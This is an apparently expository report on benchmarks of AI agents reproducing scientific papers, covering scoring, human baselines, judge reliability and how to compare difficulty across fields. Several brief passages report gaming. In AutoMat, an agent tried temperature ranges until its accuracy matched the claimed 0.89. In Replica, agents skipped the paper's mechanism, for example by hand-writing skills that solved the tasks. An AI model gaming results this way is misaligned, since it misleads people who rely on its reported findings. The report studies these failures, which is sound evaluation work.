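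Some failures were much simpler. One DFT task needed a standard file for each of three elements. The bromine file was version 1.4, and the agent assumed the caesium and lead files were too. Those two were version 1, so its downloads failed, and it concluded that the files were unavailable and gave up.

A success can also be doubtful. One claim was that a trained model predicts alloy phases with an accuracy of about 0.89 in a certain temperature range. The agent got 0.8894, but it had guessed wrong about which column of the data held the temperature. It then tried several ranges and kept the one whose accuracy was closest to 0.89. The judge gave it a 4.

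AutoMat therefore neither confirms nor refutes the high materials score in *PaperBenchX*. AutoMat used older models, and the claims it tests also cover molecular dynamics, defects in metals and ML models. Its success rate gives no partial credit, but this explains only part of the gap, since Opus 4.6's average score of 3.52 is 63% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. The judge was also stricter than human experts, especially on claims that agents had to reproduce from the paper.

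A third benchmark, *CompMat-Bench*, helps explain the difference. Zhang, Felix and colleagues (2026) split 15 materials studies into 94 single steps, such as preparing the input for a simulation or analysing its output. They ran the compute-intensive simulations in advance, so agents didn't have to run them for these steps. They also chained steps from eight of the studies into longer workflows, in which the agent runs everything. Finally, they wrote versions of the instructions with less guidance on the method.

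| Test | Tasks | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PaperBenchX*, materials area | 4 | Rubric score, average of ten agents | 84% |
| AutoMat | 85 | Success rate, worst to best agent | 23–53% |
| CompMat-Bench, single steps with full guidance | 94 | Pass rate, worst to best agent | 63–98% |
| CompMat-Bench, workflows with less guidance | 8 | Pass rate, worst to best agent | 33–88% |

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92 of the 94 single steps. Gemini 4 Carbon scored lowest, at 63%, mostly because it ran out of time on 34 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model Zhang and colleagues tested in two scaffolds, and it scored 90% in one and 91% in the other.

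Strong agents also handled the long workflows when the instructions spelled out the method. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon passed all 24 runs with full guidance and 21 with less. The other five agents passed fewer runs even with full guidance. With less guidance, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 19 passes to 13, GLM-5.3 lost only three passes, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 10 to 12, a rise small enough to be chance. So agents can do very well in materials science when the task is a well-described calculation, as in the four *PaperBenchX* tasks. Most do worse when they have to work out the procedure, as in much of AutoMat. Zhang and colleagues found that at least 31 of AutoMat's 85 claims come from a single paper, so that paper also strongly affects the benchmark's average.

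The errors agents made in CompMat-Bench depended on whether they could run the software. In one single-step task, agents had to write an input file for a simulation of two stacked crystal layers containing six types of atom. One line needed an element name for each type. The manual's example has two types and two names, and all four of the agents that Zhang and colleagues examined closely wrote only two names. Three of those agents then repeated the task five times each and made the same mistake every time. The task didn't let agents run the file, which would have produced an error message.

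In the workflows, agents could run the software and fix such mistakes, so most of the remaining errors were scientific, except among the slowest agents, which mainly ran out of time. One workflow calculates how neighbouring atoms in a magnetic crystal influence each other. An intermediate step describes the electrons with functions that should each occupy a small region of space. In nine of the 15 failed runs, agents chose unsuitable settings for this step. Either the functions spread four to eight times as widely as in successful runs, or the calculation didn't settle on an answer. The final results were off by up to 116%. The software printed the warning signs each time, but the agents continued without changing the settings.

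## Comparing scores from separate benchmarks and allowing for the difficulty of the papers

*PaperBenchX* contains no core ML papers and ReplicationBench has only 18 ML tasks, which limits comparisons between ML and other fields within either benchmark. We learn little about the fields by subtracting a score on another field's benchmark from a score on a benchmark of ML papers, because separate benchmarks differ in many other ways. Even if everything else matched, one field's papers might be harder, and finding that out requires evidence about how well people do on them.

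### Two benchmarks of ML papers

Starace and colleagues built PaperBench from 20 papers that ICML, a large ML conference, selected for special presentation in 2024. The agent gets the paper and a note from the paper's authors clarifying ambiguities, and has to write all the code itself. It can browse the web but may not open the authors' repository. It submits a script, which the evaluators run on a fresh machine with one GPU. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements of three kinds: the right code exists, the code ran, and the results match the paper.

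In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average rubric score, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the models often stopped early, so Starace and colleagues also tried a scaffold that keeps the agent working until its time runs out. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

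RECLAIM is much more recent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest on papers released with all their materials (41%) and on those missing only the trained weights (27%). Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest on papers without code (15%). Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so neither benchmark's published results cover the strongest current models.

Difficulty also varied a lot within RECLAIM. Twelve of the papers had the largest compute allowance, 96 hours on an H100 GPU, and only one of the 48 attempts at them succeeded. The agents used 6% of the allowance, so a lack of compute can't be the main reason for the failures. Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that these papers are more complex, since they more often require a full training run, while papers with smaller allowances may only require testing a model that their authors released.

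The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was writing the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. An agent could make the same mistake in economics or antenna design.

### Why subtracting the scores doesn't work

The best scores in the original tests of PaperBench and ReplicationBench were almost the same, at 21% and 22%. It would be easy to conclude that agents found ML and astrophysics about equally hard. But the two tests had little in common:

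| | PaperBench | ReplicationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025 |
| What the agent gets | The full paper and its authors' clarifications | The paper with its results masked, the data, and instructions for each task |
| What earns credit | Any requirement met, including for code that gives the wrong result | Only tasks where every number is within tolerance |
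| Time limit | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| How the papers were chosen | Highlights of one conference | Papers with obtainable data, modest computing needs and an author willing to help |

The newer model would tend to raise the astrophysics score, and the stricter grading would tend to lower it. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the similar scores could be a coincidence.

Some idea of how large such effects can be comes from comparisons in which the field stays the same, or nearly the same:

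| What changes | Higher score | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authors released (RECLAIM, best agent in each group) | 41% with code, data and weights | 15% without code | 26 points |
| The pass mark (RECLAIM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on papers without weights) | 67% at least partly reproduced | 27% reproduced | 39 points |
| Which requirements count (PaperBench, o1) | 43% for the code alone | 24% for the full rubric | 19 points |
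| The scaffold (CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.4) | 95% in Codex CLI | 51% in CORE-Agent | 44 points |
| Papers, model and scaffold together (rerunning released code) | 100% on CORE-Bench v1.1's computer science papers | 41% on RECLAIM | 59 points |

The first row is a useful reference point. If one benchmark supplies the authors' code and another withholds it, a 26-point gap between their scores need not reflect a difference in field, because a gap that large can appear within ML.

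The yardstick is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 47 points. The three groups also contain different papers, and authors who release no code may describe their methods less fully or use methods that are harder to rebuild.

The second and third rows don't have this problem, because the papers and the agent stay the same. RECLAIM's judge scores each attempt from 0 to 10 and counts 8 or more as a reproduction. If the pass mark were 6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on papers without weights would rise from 27% to 67%. A benchmark with a lenient pass mark could therefore make its field look much easier than ML.

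The gap in the last row is the most striking because both benchmarks involve rerunning released computer science code. Part of the gap arises because CORE-Bench's code is tidy and runs quickly, and the models and scaffolds also differ. Anyone who mistakenly treated the benchmarks as representing different fields would find a very large "field effect".

Some differences between benchmarks, such as the mix of papers, are easy to correct. RECLAIM has equal numbers of papers in its three groups, but among the conference papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified, 33% belonged to the first group, 44% to the second and 13% to the third. (The rest had no experiments or were impossible to reproduce from public materials.) Reweighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results to match these shares raises its overall success rate only from 27% to 30%. Reweighting can't correct for a different grader or scaffold,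 which requires running the agents again.

### Separating skill, familiarity and difficulty

Suppose that someone did run the same agent on both sets of papers, with the same materials, scaffold and grading. A gap in scores could still mean either that the agent is more familiar with one field or that the other field's papers are harder. A simple model helps to separate these two explanations:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s + f − d.

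Here p is the probability that the agent reproduces a paper, s is the agent's general skill, f is the agent's familiarity with the field, and d is the paper's difficulty. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. Such models are standard in item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

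Log-odds are better than percentages for this purpose because percentages are compressed near 0% and 100%. The gap between 60% and 40% is 0.81 in log-odds, the same as the gap between 90% and 80%. A near-perfect agent in one field can therefore have a large advantage there that looks like only a few percentage points.

Subtracting the log-odds for another field from those for ML removes general skill, which is the same on both sides:

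gap = (f for ML − f for the other field) + (d for the other field − d for ML).

The agent's scores only reveal the sum of the two brackets. To find the second one, we can give the same papers to people. For example, suppose that the agent succeeds on 60% of ML papers and 40% of another field's, and that experts in each field, with equal time, succeed on 70% and 50%:

- Agent: ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.41 + 0.41 = 0.81
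- Experts: ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.85 − 0 = 0.85

The experts' gap (0.85) is as large as the agent's (0.81), so the difficulty of the papers accounts for the agent's whole gap. The estimate of the agent's extra familiarity with ML is 0.81 − 0.85 = −0.04, or practically zero.

This conclusion assumes that the experts in the two fields are equally able. Suppose the ML experts were better at their own papers by 0.5 in log-odds, perhaps because the recruiters had more good candidates to choose from. Then difficulty would account for only 0.35 of each gap, and the remaining 0.46 of the agent's gap would come from familiarity. The success rates would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which assumption is right.

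The model also requires success rates, so a rubric score of 60% can't be used as p. It simplifies further by assuming that the same papers are difficult for people and for agents. A paper with 40 nearly identical experiments might exhaust a person but hardly slow down an agent, and the model would then overstate how hard that paper is for the agent.

Small samples also make the estimate uncertain. With 50 papers in each field, and one attempt per paper by the agent and one by an expert, the estimate of −0.04 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±1.15. An advantage at the top of that range would raise an agent from 40% to 67%. Reducing the margin to ±0.4 would take about 430 papers per field, or fewer if the agent and the experts tended to fail on the same papers, because some of the uncertainty would then cancel out.

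### How often people fail to reproduce papers

Surveys of reproducibility might seem to offer human success rates without the cost of a new experiment. Siegel and colleagues collected 19 such studies when they introduced CORE-Bench. These are some of the results:

| Field | Papers examined | Failed to reproduce | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML (2022 challenge) | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Natural language processing | 549 | 472 | 86% |
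| Psychology, first study | 35 | 13 | 37% |
| Psychology, second study | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| Economics, first study | 203 | 128 | 63% |
| Economics, second study | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Political science | 71 | 21 | 30% |
| Medicine | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Geosciences | 41 | 39 | 95% |

ML has a fairly low failure rate, but natural language processing, which now relies heavily on ML, has one of the highest. Rates also differ between studies of the same field. The researchers worked at different times, chose papers in different ways and had different standards for what counts as a reproduction.

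When these rates are put into the log-odds model, the estimated difference in difficulty depends heavily on the choice of study. If the 2022 challenge is used for ML, economics papers are harder by 1.1 with the first economics study and by 2.8 with the second. The difference between ML and the first psychology study is only 0.06. Any of these figures could plausibly be used to correct for difficulty, and the choice would largely determine whether an agent appeared to be better at ML.

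Sources disagree about another ML entry in the collection, a 2019 study by Edward Raff. Siegel and colleagues list it among studies where code and data were available, with 82 failures in 255 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues describe it as an attempt to reproduce papers *without* the authors' code and report 162 successes, which leaves 93 failures. If Salunkhe and colleagues are right about the method, the study measures reimplementation and should not be compared with the others.

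The success rate would then be 64%, about the same as in the 2022 challenge, where participants had the authors' code. So these two human samples show no drop comparable to the one agents had in RECLAIM when there was no code. But the papers, people and standards all differ, so it's hard to tell whether people depend less on the code than agents do.

A more basic problem is that a high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean the work is difficult. Even a brilliant researcher will fail if a dataset is missing. In six of the 28 cases in the 2022 challenge, participants could not fully reproduce the results even after contacting the papers' authors. Most of the benchmarks outside ML screen out papers like these, so the survey rates include papers that agents are never tested on.

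Screening can make the field with less reproducible papers look easier. At the rates above, a benchmark that keeps only papers people have managed to reproduce would keep 64% of ML papers but only 10% of the papers in the second economics study. The remaining economics papers might be unusually well organized, so an agent could do better on them than on the ML papers, even though economics papers are much harder to reproduce in general.

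Failure rates are therefore most useful for judging how well a benchmark's papers represent their field. They could help correct for difficulty only if the benchmark sampled papers without screening them and human replicators had the same materials and pass mark as the agents.

### What happens when people attempt the tasks

PaperBench has a human baseline made under nearly the same conditions as the agents' attempts. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in ML, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. The participants worked part-time on papers they felt confident about, and could use AI assistants. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

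On the three papers with 48 hours of work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead in the early hours, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. A human baseline that stopped after three hours would have shown o1 ahead. When expert scores are used to correct for difficulty, the time the experts get can therefore change the result, especially if one field's software takes longer to run.

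In this baseline, experts with two days per paper got less than half of the credit, so an average score of 100% is an unrealistic standard. The baseline can't show whether ML papers are harder than others, because nobody has given astronomers or economists an equivalent test. It also takes the best of three attempts, which overstates how well a typical expert would do, so a baseline in another field would have to use the best of three as well to be comparable.

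A large baseline is unlikely because it would take so much work. At 48 hours per paper, 430 papers in each of two fields would take about 41,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work by one person.

The largest human experiment is in social science. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that either worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight. The teams tried to reproduce published results, looked for errors in the code and proposed further checks on the findings. The reproduction rates were 94% for human-only teams, 91% for AI-assisted teams and 37% for AI-led teams.

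Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI-led teams did badly just because they had weaker researchers. The human-only rate suggests that people can nearly always reproduce these papers, so most of the AI-led teams' failures were not due to broken materials. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as probably a lower bound on what AI can do. Claude Code did far better on Alizadeh and colleagues' social science benchmark, although the papers and grading were different.

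Human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than AI-assisted teams, although their reproduction rates were similar. In an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams. A correction based only on reproduction rates would therefore not apply to a benchmark like *REPRO-Bench*, where agents must judge whether a paper is sound.

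The experiment had no ML papers, and borrowing an ML figure from PaperBench would be a mistake, because human scores have the same confounds as the agents' scores. People got 94% in social science and 41% in ML, but this gap doesn't show that ML is vastly harder, since the 94% is a success rate for teams that had the original code and the 41% is a rubric score for individuals who had to write their own.

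A smaller study avoids several of these problems. Nadgir and colleagues had the same five people try to reproduce one result from each of 10 ML papers and 10 social science papers, using the authors' code. All five had a master's degree in data science. Two or three of them attempted each paper, at least one by hand and at least one with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4. Each attempt could take up to three hours.

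At least one attempt matched the published result for all 10 social science papers and for eight of the 10 ML papers. For a paper on a language model for Basque, the attempts gave a different number from the published one, and for a paper on defences against deliberately misleading inputs, they produced no result. This is only weak evidence that the ML papers were harder, because if two of the 20 papers had failed at random, both would have been ML papers 24% of the time.

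Using the same five people in both fields avoids assuming that the experts in each field were equally able, but it requires assuming that these five were equally at home in both. Their training in data science probably brought them closer to ML, so the real difference in difficulty could be larger than it looks. On the other hand, the ML papers had all won awards, so they may have been better documented than usual, and the social science papers included two that earlier replicators could not reproduce perfectly.

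The results also combine attempts with and without AI, so they aren't a pure human baseline. The log-odds model can't use a score of 10 out of 10, because its log-odds are infinite.

The time each attempt took could be more informative. Attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long on average as attempts with the agent. Five of the 25 attempts by hand reached the three-hour limit, and none of those with the agent did. Nadgir and colleagues report these times only for the two fields combined. Separate figures for ML and social science would show whether one set of papers took people longer, even where everyone succeeded.

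### Measuring difficulty by time

Ye and colleagues also used time to rate difficulty in ReplicationBench. Experts estimated how long each task would take an astronomer who hadn't worked on the paper, on a scale from 1 (a few minutes) to 9 (several weeks). They gave 72 of the 111 tasks a rating of 4 or less, and only 13 a rating of 7 or more.

The scale is logarithmic. If a rating of 1 means five minutes and a rating of 9 means three 40-hour weeks, each step multiplies the time by about 2.5.

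To turn these times into a correction, one has to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do by themselves, has estimated this for software tasks. It describes a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), success depends on how the horizon h compares with the length of the task t:

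ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t).

This is a version of the earlier model that uses human time as a proxy for difficulty and combines skill and familiarity in the horizon. On METR's software tasks, β is about 0.6, so the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time a task's length doubles.

If the same value held for replication, an agent that succeeds on 60% of papers would succeed on 40% of papers that take experts about two and a half times as long. That increase in time is roughly one step on Ye and colleagues' nine-point scale, so a one-step difference in average difficulty could produce a 20-percentage-point gap between fields.

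The ratings can help compare tasks within astrophysics, where agents scored lower on tasks with higher ratings. They would help compare tasks across fields only if experts in other fields used the same scale in the same way. The ratings are also estimates, and people often misjudge how long unfamiliar work will take. If ML experts were more optimistic than astronomers, ML tasks would get lower ratings for the same amount of work.

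METR has applied its method to nine existing benchmarks. As of March 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and multiple-choice science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or web pages. By the formula above, with β at 0.6, a model that completes half of the software tasks of a given length would complete about 3% of the computer-use tasks that take people equally long.

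This comparison already accounts for human time, so longer tasks can't explain the gap, but poor tools might. In one of the computer-use benchmarks, 75% of the failures examined included inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent can therefore do very badly in an area because of how it interacts with the software, even if its reasoning is good enough.

The similar results for software and science questions suggest that scientific knowledge isn't a general weakness. But answering a question about chemistry is very different from reproducing a chemistry paper, and none of the nine benchmarks tests replication. The models are also old, so the comparison is better evidence of how far domains can differ than of how well current agents perform.

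The time a task takes people is not always a good measure of its difficulty either. METR found that models' success fell steeply as competitive programming tasks got longer, but that the length of a video hardly affected their success on questions about it. On the science questions, the best models did almost as well on those that took people longest as on the quicker ones, so METR could not measure their time horizons reliably. Before using time to compare ML papers with other papers, one would have to check that it predicts success in both groups.

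The estimates are also imprecise, even in the domain that METR has studied most closely. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With β at 0.6, the ends of that interval are about 2.1 apart in log-odds, more than twice the gap in the worked example.

Estimates of how long a task takes also depend on who is assumed to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its horizons are closest to the work of someone with little background on the project, such as a new hire. Ye and colleagues' ratings assume a specialist in astrophysics. A specialist might count the stars in a familiar catalogue in minutes, while a newcomer would need an afternoon to learn the file format. If the ML times came from newcomers and the astrophysics times from specialists, the ML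 papers would look harder than they are, and an agent that did equally well on both would appear to be better at ML.

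## Testing the same agents on ML papers and other papers under the same rules

Many of the problems with comparing separate benchmarks disappear if one team gives the same agents both ML papers and other papers, with the same tools, time limit and grader. Falck and colleagues came close to this with Replica, the set of tasks on which they trained and tested their own agent. They found AI-for-science papers were generally harder than ML papers for all the agents. But the two groups of papers differ in age and the computing power they need, and it's unclear whether the grader is equally strict with both.

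### Recreating a missing figure

Falck and colleagues at the company Inherent made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. 242 of the tasks come from ML papers published between 1990 and 2026, and 68 come from AI-for-science papers from between 2012 and 2026. In each task, the agent has to recreate one results figure. A language model found the figures and blacked them out, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

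The agent gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption and an internet connection. It may not look up the original paper or use code derived from it. If it has to shrink an experiment to fit the limit of one hour on a seventh of a GPU, it should explain what it changed. It loses credit if it shrinks an experiment that would have fitted within the limit.

Two of the ML tasks show how much the work varies. One takes very little computing power and comes from a 2000 paper on boosting, a method that combines many simple rules into one accurate classifier. The agent generates points with ten random coordinates and labels each point by whether the sum of its squared coordinates is above a threshold. It then fits a boosted model in which each rule uses only one coordinate, and plots what the model learned about each one. All ten coordinates affect the label in the same way, so the plot should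 show ten similar U-shaped curves.

The other task comes from a 2025 paper on how language models learn facts. The agent has to invent people, train a small language model on their biographies and measure how confident the model is when it is wrong. It then trains the model on biographies of new people, with and without some of the old ones mixed in. The figure should show that the new training quickly damages the model's memory of the old people, and that mixing in old biographies only partly prevents this. The agent has to choose a model small enough to train in time but large enough to show the effect.

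Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task. It doesn't see the original figure, so the rubric concentrates on the paper's claim and not on details such as axis ranges. GPT-5.5 then acts as the judge. It has ten minutes to inspect the agent's code, logs and figure, compare them with the original figure, and rerun code if necessary. It gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria:

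- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the code carries out the experiment that the paper describes
- whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power
- whether the agent followed the rules and reported its work honestly

The overall score is the average of the five. In the boosting task, an agent whose rules used several coordinates at once would get about half the credit for the third criterion, because its model could not be split into one curve per coordinate.

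### How well people agree with the judge

To check the judge, Falck and colleagues had 19 people rank six attempts at the same task from best to worst. The participants had PhDs or were studying for them, and they ranked attempts at ten tasks in all. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Six attempts make 15 pairs. If two rankings order nine pairs the same way and six differently, τ is (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.2. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The last column of this table converts each τ into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which is (1 + τ) / 2 if there are no ties.

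| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

(The simpler judge is the same model with one fixed set of instructions for every task.)

The rubric judge is fairly consistent, but its agreement with people is low, partly because people disagree with each other about what makes a good replication. Human disagreement doesn't fully explain the low agreement, since a judge that matched the average human opinion would agree with individuals more than they agree with each other. Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed a lot, so agreement with people could be higher on ordinary tasks. When the judges ranked two attempts in opposite orders, people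 agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance.

A bigger problem for comparing fields is that people only ranked attempts at the same task. Suppose the judge gives three attempts at an ML task 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and three attempts at a chemistry task 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If people ranked each set in the same order as the judge, τ would be 1 for both, but that wouldn't show whether the chemistry attempts were worse or the chemistry rubric was stricter. All ten tasks also came from ML papers.

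A second study did include AI-for-science papers, which supplied 11 of its 29 tasks. People agreed with the judge's clear favorite in 29 of 41 rankings of three attempts each, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This makes it less likely that the judge's scores are arbitrary. But people again compared only attempts at the same task, so the study doesn't show that a score of 0.6 means the same thing in chemistry as in ML.

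### The gap between the two groups

Falck and colleagues ran four agents eight times each on every task: Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex, and their own agent, Faraday. Faraday had trained on the ML tasks, so a lower score on AI-for-science papers could partly reflect that training. The other three had no training on Replica, so their results are more useful for comparing ML papers with other papers.

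Within ML, papers on language models and other language processing were the hardest, and papers on classical ML and statistics were the easiest. The agents without Replica training struggled with much the same topics.

The size of the gap between ML and AI-for-science must therefore depend on which ML papers are in the sample. Suppose an agent scores 80% on classical ML papers and 60% on papers about modern neural networks, whatever field they come from. If half of the ML papers are classical and all the AI-for-science papers use modern neural networks, the agent averages 70% on ML and 60% on AI-for-science. The 10-point gap would disappear if the ML sample included only papers about modern neural networks.

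Falck and colleagues suggest that AI-for-science papers may be harder because they require expertise from several domains, but they didn't test this. One of their examples, a figure from GNoME, fits this idea. GNoME used ML to discover new materials, and part of the figure shows how well a model trained on atoms at low temperatures predicts the forces on atoms at high temperatures. GPT-5.5 generated both the low- and high-temperature data with a function that had no temperature setting, so the data didn't contain the temperature change shown on its figure's axis.

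Agents took similar shortcuts on ML papers. One figure tests whether Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, benefits on new tasks from skills it learned by exploring. Claude wrote the skills by hand, including ones that solved the new tasks, so nothing in its experiment depended on learning. In both cases, the agent left out the mechanism behind the paper's claim. Falck and colleagues picked both from the attempts that Faraday beat by the widest margins, so the examples don't show how common such shortcuts are in either field.

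### How much of the gap could come from age and computing needs

Every agent scored lower on newer ML papers. Falck and colleagues speculate that this is because models have seen less text about newer papers, and because newer papers tend to use more computing power, which makes it harder to design a good smaller version. Either explanation could apply equally well to AI-for-science papers.

The AI-for-science papers are probably several years newer on average. Falck and colleagues describe about 40 of the 100 papers individually. The 28 ML papers among them date from 2014 on average, and the 13 AI-for-science papers from 2021. These papers aren't a random sample, but if the seven-year difference is typical, a drop in scores of one percentage point per publication year would add about seven points to the gap.

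A simple adjustment would be to fit the equation

score = a − b × (year − 2012) + c × F,

where F is 1 for an AI-for-science paper and 0 for an ML paper. Here b is the drop in score per year, and c is the difference between the two groups among papers of the same age. If c were close to zero, age alone could account for the gap. The comparison should leave out ML papers from before 2012, because there are no AI-for-science papers of that age to compare them with.

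Even papers from the same year can need very different amounts of computing power. The AI-for-science papers include GraphCast and FourCastNet, which forecast global weather, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. A seventh of a GPU is more than enough for a statistics paper from 2001 but very little for these models. Every paper has the same time limit, which forces agents to shrink some experiments much more than others.

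Agents don't always use the time they have, though. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study GPT-5.5's attempts at the ML tasks and write better instructions for it. In those instructions, Opus warned that agents often submit with more than 40 minutes left. So a longer time limit alone might not help much, but a larger GPU could still allow a more faithful experiment.

Falck and colleagues also tested agents on eight tasks with enough resources to run the original experiments at full size, up to eight hours on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. Five tasks came from AI-for-science papers and three from ML papers. Full-size runs are a good way to keep scaled-down experiments from distorting the comparison between fields, but eight tasks with one attempt per agent are far too few to make that comparison. The researchers used the tasks to compare Faraday with Claude.

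The different agents all did worse on the AI-for-science papers, but they all attempted the same papers, so this could be because Falck and colleagues happened to pick difficult ones. Replica has about three tasks per paper on average. If that holds for the AI-for-science papers, the 68 tasks come from only about 22 papers.

Nearly all the AI-for-science papers that Falck and colleagues describe are also about ML methods. GraphCast is a neural network trained on weather records, and another paper uses a neural network to design molecules. The comparison is between ML alone and ML combined with another science, so it can't show how agents would do on an economics regression or an antenna simulation.

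### One tool for papers from four fields

*VERITAS* (Liu, Tjiaranata and Tan, 2026) covers a wider range of science. It tests a replication tool on 65 papers from CORE-Bench and ReplicationBench, spanning computer science, social science, medicine and astrophysics. The total matches the 45 test papers in the original CORE-Bench plus the 20 in ReplicationBench, which would mean 18 papers from computer science, 14 from social science, 13 from medicine and 20 from astrophysics.

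The tool, also called VERITAS, directs a coding agent such as Claude Code. It takes a paper, a code repository or both, and works in three stages:

1. It extracts the paper's claims.
2. It runs the paper's method and fixes problems as they come up.
3. It judges each claim against the results of the runs.

VERITAS then gives the paper a replication score that weights claims by importance. It also returns the repaired code and a list of every fix, with each fix rated by severity.

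Liu and colleagues compared VERITAS with two set-ups of Claude Code that used the same model and computing environment. VERITAS did best on every measure on both benchmarks. This suggests that one procedure can help with quite different papers, but the experiment compared tools rather than fields. VERITAS could also lead on CORE-Bench as a whole and still be weak in one of its three fields.

Using one tool on all 65 papers still doesn't make the fields directly comparable. CORE-Bench gives agents each paper's original code, whereas ReplicationBench has them rebuild the analysis without that code. If agents did worse on the astrophysics papers, the reason could be the subject or the missing code. The papers from the other three fields all come with code, but the best agents now score too high on CORE-Bench to show much of a gap between those fields.

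VERITAS works with or without a repository, so it could help separate the effect of a paper's field from the effect of having its code. Someone could run it on computer science and astrophysics papers whose code is public, both with the code and without it. If the gap between the fields stayed the same in both conditions, missing code would be an unlikely explanation. If the gap appeared only without code, that would suggest that agents have more trouble filling in what astrophysics papers leave out.

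The sample would still be small. With 18 computer science papers and 20 astrophysics papers, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their average replication scores would be about ±16 points if individual papers' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points. The list of fixes might be more informative than the scores, since it would show which field's code needed more repair.

### Perfect scores on four scientific ML papers

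*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports much better results on work that resembles Replica's AI-for-science papers. Hans and Bilionis chose four papers that use ML to study physical systems. Two concern physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a physical equation as well as fit data. The third describes a way to find a system's governing equations by choosing a few terms from a long list of candidates. The fourth describes a method that combines physical laws with noisy measurements to estimate an unknown field, such as the temperature across a surface.

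The agent gets the paper's source files, including its figures, but may not use the authors' code. It lists the results to reproduce, which Hans and Bilionis call targets, and decides how to judge each one. For example, it might require an error below 5% for a numerical result, or a curve with the right shape for a figure. The agent then writes the code, runs the experiments and records the evidence. Separate checks confirm that the evidence exists, that it came from a real run and that the agent did not copy a figure from the paper.

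The agent matched all 158 targets and passed the final check in all twelve runs. A run can pass the final check only if all its targets have matched, so these are not two separate successes. The agent also chose the targets and the rules for accepting them, and it could see the published results while doing so. Its 100% success rate is therefore not comparable with a score from Replica, where the original figure is hidden and a separate model writes the rubric.

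Hans and Bilionis acknowledge that the runs were not equally good. The runs differed in how the agent divided each paper into targets, how closely its numbers matched the published ones, how long it took, and how many experiments it had to replace. An agent that lists a few broad targets has an easier job than one that lists many precise ones, but both would get a perfect score.

The results show that an agent can rebuild a scientific ML paper's experiments without the original code when the method is well known and the data is available or easy to generate. They also show that combining ML and physics isn't always an obstacle. Replica includes one of the same papers on physics-informed neural networks, and its task is to recreate a figure in which a network predicts how a system will change over one very large time step. Running Hans and Bilionis's agent on that task, with Replica's time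 limit and judge, would show how much of the agent's success comes from the more generous conditions of its original test.

### Matching a result by any method

In *NatureBench* (2026), agents get the scientific problem from a paper in *Nature* or one of its sister journals and try to match or beat the paper's best published result. They can use any method, so the benchmark doesn't test replication.

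Suppose a paper uses a detailed model of molecules' chemistry to predict with 85% accuracy whether they are toxic. An agent that reached 87% with a standard ML method would succeed in *NatureBench*, but it would fail to replicate the paper because it never tested the paper's model. A faithful replication that reached only 83% might fail in *NatureBench*. A high score could therefore mean that agents are good at solving scientific problems with ML, but it doesn't tell us whether they can reproduce other scientists' work.

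### Whether ML papers are easier

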